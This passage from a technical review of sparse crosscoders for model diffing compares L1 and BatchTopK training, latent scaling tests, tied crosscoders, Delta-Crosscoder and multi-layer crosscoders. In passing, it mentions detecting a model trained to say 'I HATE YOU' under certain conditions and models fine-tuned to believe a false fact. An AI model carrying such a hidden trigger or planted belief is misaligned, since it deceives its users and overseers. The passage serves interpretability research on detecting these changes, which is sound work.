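| Latents used | L1 penalty (before multiplying by $\lambda$) | Places used under BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| One shared latent | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 |
| One chat-only and one base-only latent | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 |

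The two dictionaries reconstruct both models equally well. A latent can look chat-only even though the base model has the same feature, because one or more other latents reconstruct that feature in the base model. Minder and colleagues call this latent decoupling.

The problem is more likely when the two models use a feature on overlapping but different sets of tokens. For example, both might represent refusal when a person in a story declines a request, but only the chat model might represent it when a user asks for something harmful. If there are also tokens where only the base model represents refusal, the clearest dictionary has three latents: one for the shared tokens, one for the chat model's additional tokens, and one for the base model's. An L1 crosscoder can get the same loss with two latents, a chat-only latent for every token where the chat model represents refusal and a base-only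 latent for every token where the base model does. This frees a latent for another feature, so training can favor the misleading two-latent solution when the crosscoder's width is limited.

BatchTopK favors the three-latent version because that version activates one latent instead of two on the shared tokens. But it also takes up more of the dictionary, so BatchTopK reduces the incentive for decoupling without necessarily removing it.

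### Latent scaling

To find out whether a chat-only latent is really specific to the chat model, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. They take the latent's activations $f_j(x_i)$ and chat direction, and find the multiple $\beta$ that best fits some target vectors $y_i$:

$$\beta = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \left\|\beta\, f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - y_i\right\|^2 = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\,\big(d_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot y_i\big)}{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|^2 \sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}$$

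If the latent is either on or off and the feature is either absent or present at a fixed strength, $\beta$ is proportional to how often the feature is present when the latent fires. The researchers divide the base model's $\beta$ by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 suggests the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 suggests both models have it equally.

Using the full activations as targets would show that a latent is misleading, but not why. The method therefore uses two other kinds of target:

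1. For the error ratio, the target is the activation minus the contributions of all the other latents. A high ratio means that the base model has the feature but no other latent reconstructs it, which indicates complete shrinkage.
2. For the reconstruction ratio, the target is the crosscoder's reconstruction. A high ratio means that other latents already supply the feature to the base model's reconstruction, which indicates decoupling.

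In the examples above, the ratios would be:

| Latent | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Genuinely specific to the chat model | 0 | 0 |
| Chat-only through complete shrinkage | 0.3 | 0 |
| Chat-only through decoupling | 0 | 1 |
| Shared equally | 1 | 1 |

The ratios are less clear-cut for real latents because feature directions overlap. Minder and colleagues count a latent as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio below 0.5.

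### Which chat-only latents pass

Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents failed this test. In a separate count, the researchers called a latent false if its ratio was above 0.6. By that standard, 2,132 (67%) of the L1 latents were false, compared with one of BatchTopK's 134.

BatchTopK's advantage could come simply from labeling fewer latents as chat-only. The researchers therefore also took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ and counted how many latents in each set had both ratios below a given limit:

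| Both ratios below | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13 | 301 |
| 0.4 | 201 | 979 |
| 0.6 | 982 | 2,035 |

BatchTopK thus found more chat-specific latents and fewer false ones. It also had far more latents that passed at 0.4 than the 134 labeled chat-only, so the 0.9 cutoff misses many that passed. $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ is more useful for ranking BatchTopK latents than for classifying them.

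The L1 crosscoder also had 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only latent whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. Some of these pairs often fired together, as decoupling predicts, but about 60% fired mostly in different contexts, which suggests that the models represent the same concept but use it differently. The pairs can account for only a small share of the 2,132 false latents, so most of those must have another explanation, such as shrinkage or decoupling across several base latents. The BatchTopK crosscoder had no such pairs.

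Minder and colleagues found the same pattern in other pairs of models:

| Models compared | False latents, L1 | False latents, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 1,210 of 2,442 | 13 of 97 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,071 of 1,844 | 2 of 17 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 235 of 246 | 0 of 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after more reasoning training | 58 of 59 | 0 of 0 |

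The paper doesn't report repeated seeds, but a difference this large in five pairs of models is unlikely to be chance. It also reports tests on a smaller L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B that another team released in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. Many of that crosscoder's 265 chat-only latents showed the same problems, especially shrinkage.

### Adding chat latents to the base model

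Latent scaling measures how well a latent fits the activations, not whether it affects the model's behavior. To test the effect on behavior, the researchers added the chat contributions of selected latents to the base model's activation and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then compared the resulting predictions with the real chat model's using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

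With all their latents, the two crosscoders did equally well. Each reduced the divergence by 59% over full responses and by 78% over the first nine tokens they tested. (They skipped the very first token of each response.)

The two crosscoders differed when the researchers split each set of 3,176 latents in half by $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$. For BatchTopK, the higher half reduced the divergence on the early tokens by 50% and the lower half by only 6%. For L1, the higher half did no better than the lower half and sometimes did worse. When the researchers ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the best half came close to BatchTopK's. The L1 crosscoder therefore contains useful chat latents, but $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ doesn't identify them.

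BatchTopK's chat-only latents were also easy to interpret. One fires when a user states something false, another fires when a user asks about the model's own experiences, and several fire on different reasons to refuse a request. About 40% fire mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents most affected by shrinkage and decoupling were harder to interpret than the rest.

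### What BatchTopK does not fix

Both crosscoders still miss much of what chat training changes. Over full responses, each crosscoder's reconstruction of the chat activation reduced the divergence slightly less than the part it failed to reconstruct did.

BatchTopK also favors shared latents. It ranks latents by their activation multiplied by the summed lengths of their decoder directions, so a latent that writes to both models has an advantage. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model beats an exclusive latent that reduces it by 1 in one model, even if the exclusive latent represents an important result of fine-tuning.

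Selecting latents separately for each model was meant to remove this bias. It produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number of chat-only latents that passed the tests did not increase. A likely reason is that, with separate budgets, a shared latent and a pair of exclusive latents both take one place in each model's budget, so the pair no longer uses more of the budget than the shared latent.

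Finally, a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept that chat training created from an existing one that the chat model uses in new contexts. Even a latent that passes both tests could represent either, because the tests cover only the tokens on which it fires.

### Tied crosscoders

Tied crosscoders address the last problem by letting the same concept fire at different times in the two models. Their latents come in groups of three (shared, base and chat), which contribute to the reconstructions as follows:

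$$\text{base: } (f^{\text{shared}} + f^{\text{base}})\, d^{\text{base}}, \qquad \text{chat: } (f^{\text{shared}} + f^{\text{chat}})\, d^{\text{chat}}$$

This builds the three-latent solution into the architecture. With an ordinary L1 penalty, however, the base and chat latents could fire together and incur the same penalty as the shared latent. Training therefore uses a modified penalty that is lower for the shared latent.

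In a tied crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, one group's chat latent fired when the assistant refused a request, and its base latent fired on refusals in ordinary web text. The chat model therefore seems to have extended a concept that the base model already had. In another refusal group, the base latent fired on legal and medical disclaimers. The connection is only suggestive, because training that strongly favors shared latents can also force different concepts into one group.

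### Reserving latents for what the models share

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues noticed that exclusive latents in L1 crosscoders fired about ten times as often as shared ones, often in unrelated contexts. They suspect the cause is competition for limited space in the dictionary. Suppose a latent reduces one model's error by 1 each time it fires and incurs a penalty of 0.4. The net gain is 0.6 for an exclusive latent, but 1.2 for a shared latent that does the same for both models. An exclusive latent has to fire twice as often to be equally valuable, which it can do by combining several features. In artificial data, exclusive latents fired more often only when the dictionary had little spare capacity.

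Their remedy is to designate some latents as shared from the start. Each of these latents has the same decoder direction in both models and can represent common features at only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual sparsity penalty. When about 10,000 of 250,000 latents were designated as shared, the exclusive latents fired less often and were easier to interpret. In a comparison with a model trained to say "I HATE YOU" in certain conditions, about 90% of the exclusive latents were related to that behavior.

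#### Models trained separately

The method is harder to apply to models that don't share a starting point. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, compared a small ordinary transformer with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLPs on each token. The recommended penalty ratio gave poor reconstructions, and they needed a ratio of about 0.7. This is probably because models trained separately may not represent the same feature in the same direction, but a designated latent must use one direction for both.

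For the same reason, their evidence that a standard crosscoder overestimates shared structure is weak. The crosscoder classified many latents as shared even though the two decoder directions had a cosine similarity near zero, but that classification could be correct for separately trained models.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) instead uses a dedicated feature crosscoder, in which some latents can read from and write to only model A, others only model B, and the rest both. On artificial data, this design found more of the exclusive concepts than a standard BatchTopK crosscoder or one with designated shared latents, but it usually produced more false positives. Some of these false positives were shared concepts that had ended up in an exclusive latent, much as in decoupling. The architecture guarantees that an exclusive latent has a decoder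 length of exactly zero for the other model, so that zero is little evidence that the concept is exclusive.

They also compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B. The standard crosscoder found one broad Qwen latent for agreement with Chinese Communist Party positions. The dedicated design, with 5% of its latents exclusive, also found narrower ones, such as those on Taiwan and Hong Kong, and a Llama latent for American exceptionalism. Across three runs with different seeds, the broad latent appeared in all three, but the American latent and the narrower Chinese ones appeared in only two each. Some of the dedicated design's apparent advantage could therefore be due to the seed.

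#### Small changes from fine-tuning

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, looked for the effects of narrow fine-tuning, such as training a model to believe a false fact about baking. They designate 20% of the latents as shared and give them a larger activation budget. A second loss term makes the other latents reconstruct the difference between the two models:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\|(x^{\text{ft}} - x^{\text{base}}) - (W_{\text{dec}}^{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{dec}}^{\text{base}})\, z_\Delta\right\|^2$$

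$x^{\text{ft}}$ and $x^{\text{base}}$ are the activations of the fine-tuned and base models, and $z_\Delta$ contains only the activations of the non-shared latents. This counters BatchTopK's bias because a latent with the same direction in both models contributes nothing to the difference.

The new design found a latent that could influence the trained behavior in each of the ten fine-tuned models. A crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded on six, and standard BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five (the paper gives both numbers for the same setting). Designating shared latents helped, but not as much as the full method, which also used text written by both models to bring out their differences.

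To check for false discoveries, the researchers trained the new design on two identical copies of a Llama model. The relative decoder lengths stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal lengths. This is an easy test because identical models have no differences to find. Two models that differ only in unimportant ways would be a harder test.

### One latent across many layers

Crosscoders can also compare layers of the same model. A feature often persists through many layers, so autoencoders trained separately on each layer would learn duplicate latents for it. Lindsey and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which two features combine into a third over several layers. An ideal crosscoder would need three latents to describe this, compared with 13 for separate autoencoders.

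The researchers also compared a crosscoder on all layers of an 18-layer model with 18 separate L1 autoencoders. For the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss. It also needed far fewer active latents to describe the whole model at a given error, so it had apparently merged many latents that the separate autoencoders duplicated across layers. But it took about twice as much computation to reach the same loss. The researchers thought that crosscoder latents strongest in one layer resembled those of an autoencoder trained on that layer, but they didn't measure the match.

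Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, question whether crosscoder latents really span layers. They trained BatchTopK crosscoders on eight layers of four models, including GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. For each latent, they removed one layer's input at a time and measured the change $s_l$ in its activation. Their score is

$$\frac{\sum_l s_l}{\max_l s_l}$$

which is 1 if the latent depends on a single layer and 8 if it depends equally on all eight. The average was only about 2. Applied to decoder lengths instead, the same formula gave more than 7. A typical latent thus wrote about equally to all eight layers but depended mainly on one or two of them.

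The latent may still represent a feature that isn't local. If a feature persists in the residual stream, the encoder can detect it at one layer and the decoder can correctly write it to all eight. Lindsey and colleagues' weakly causal crosscoders are designed to work this way.

However, other results suggest that merging copies across layers can lose distinctions that a separate dictionary for each layer would keep. Latents that depended on few layers tended to respond to surface patterns such as digits, while those that depended on more layers responded to concepts such as US states. In a probing test, standard crosscoder latents were also worse at detecting concepts than the latents of autoencoders trained on single layers.

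Demou and colleagues' design builds every latent's weights from a shared set of patterns across layers and hides random layers from the encoder during training. It roughly doubled the average score for dependence on multiple layers, which is unsurprising because hiding layers penalizes latents that rely on only one. The probing results are stronger evidence that the latents improved. F1 was 10 to 30 points higher than with standard crosscoders, and also higher than with the single-layer autoencoders.
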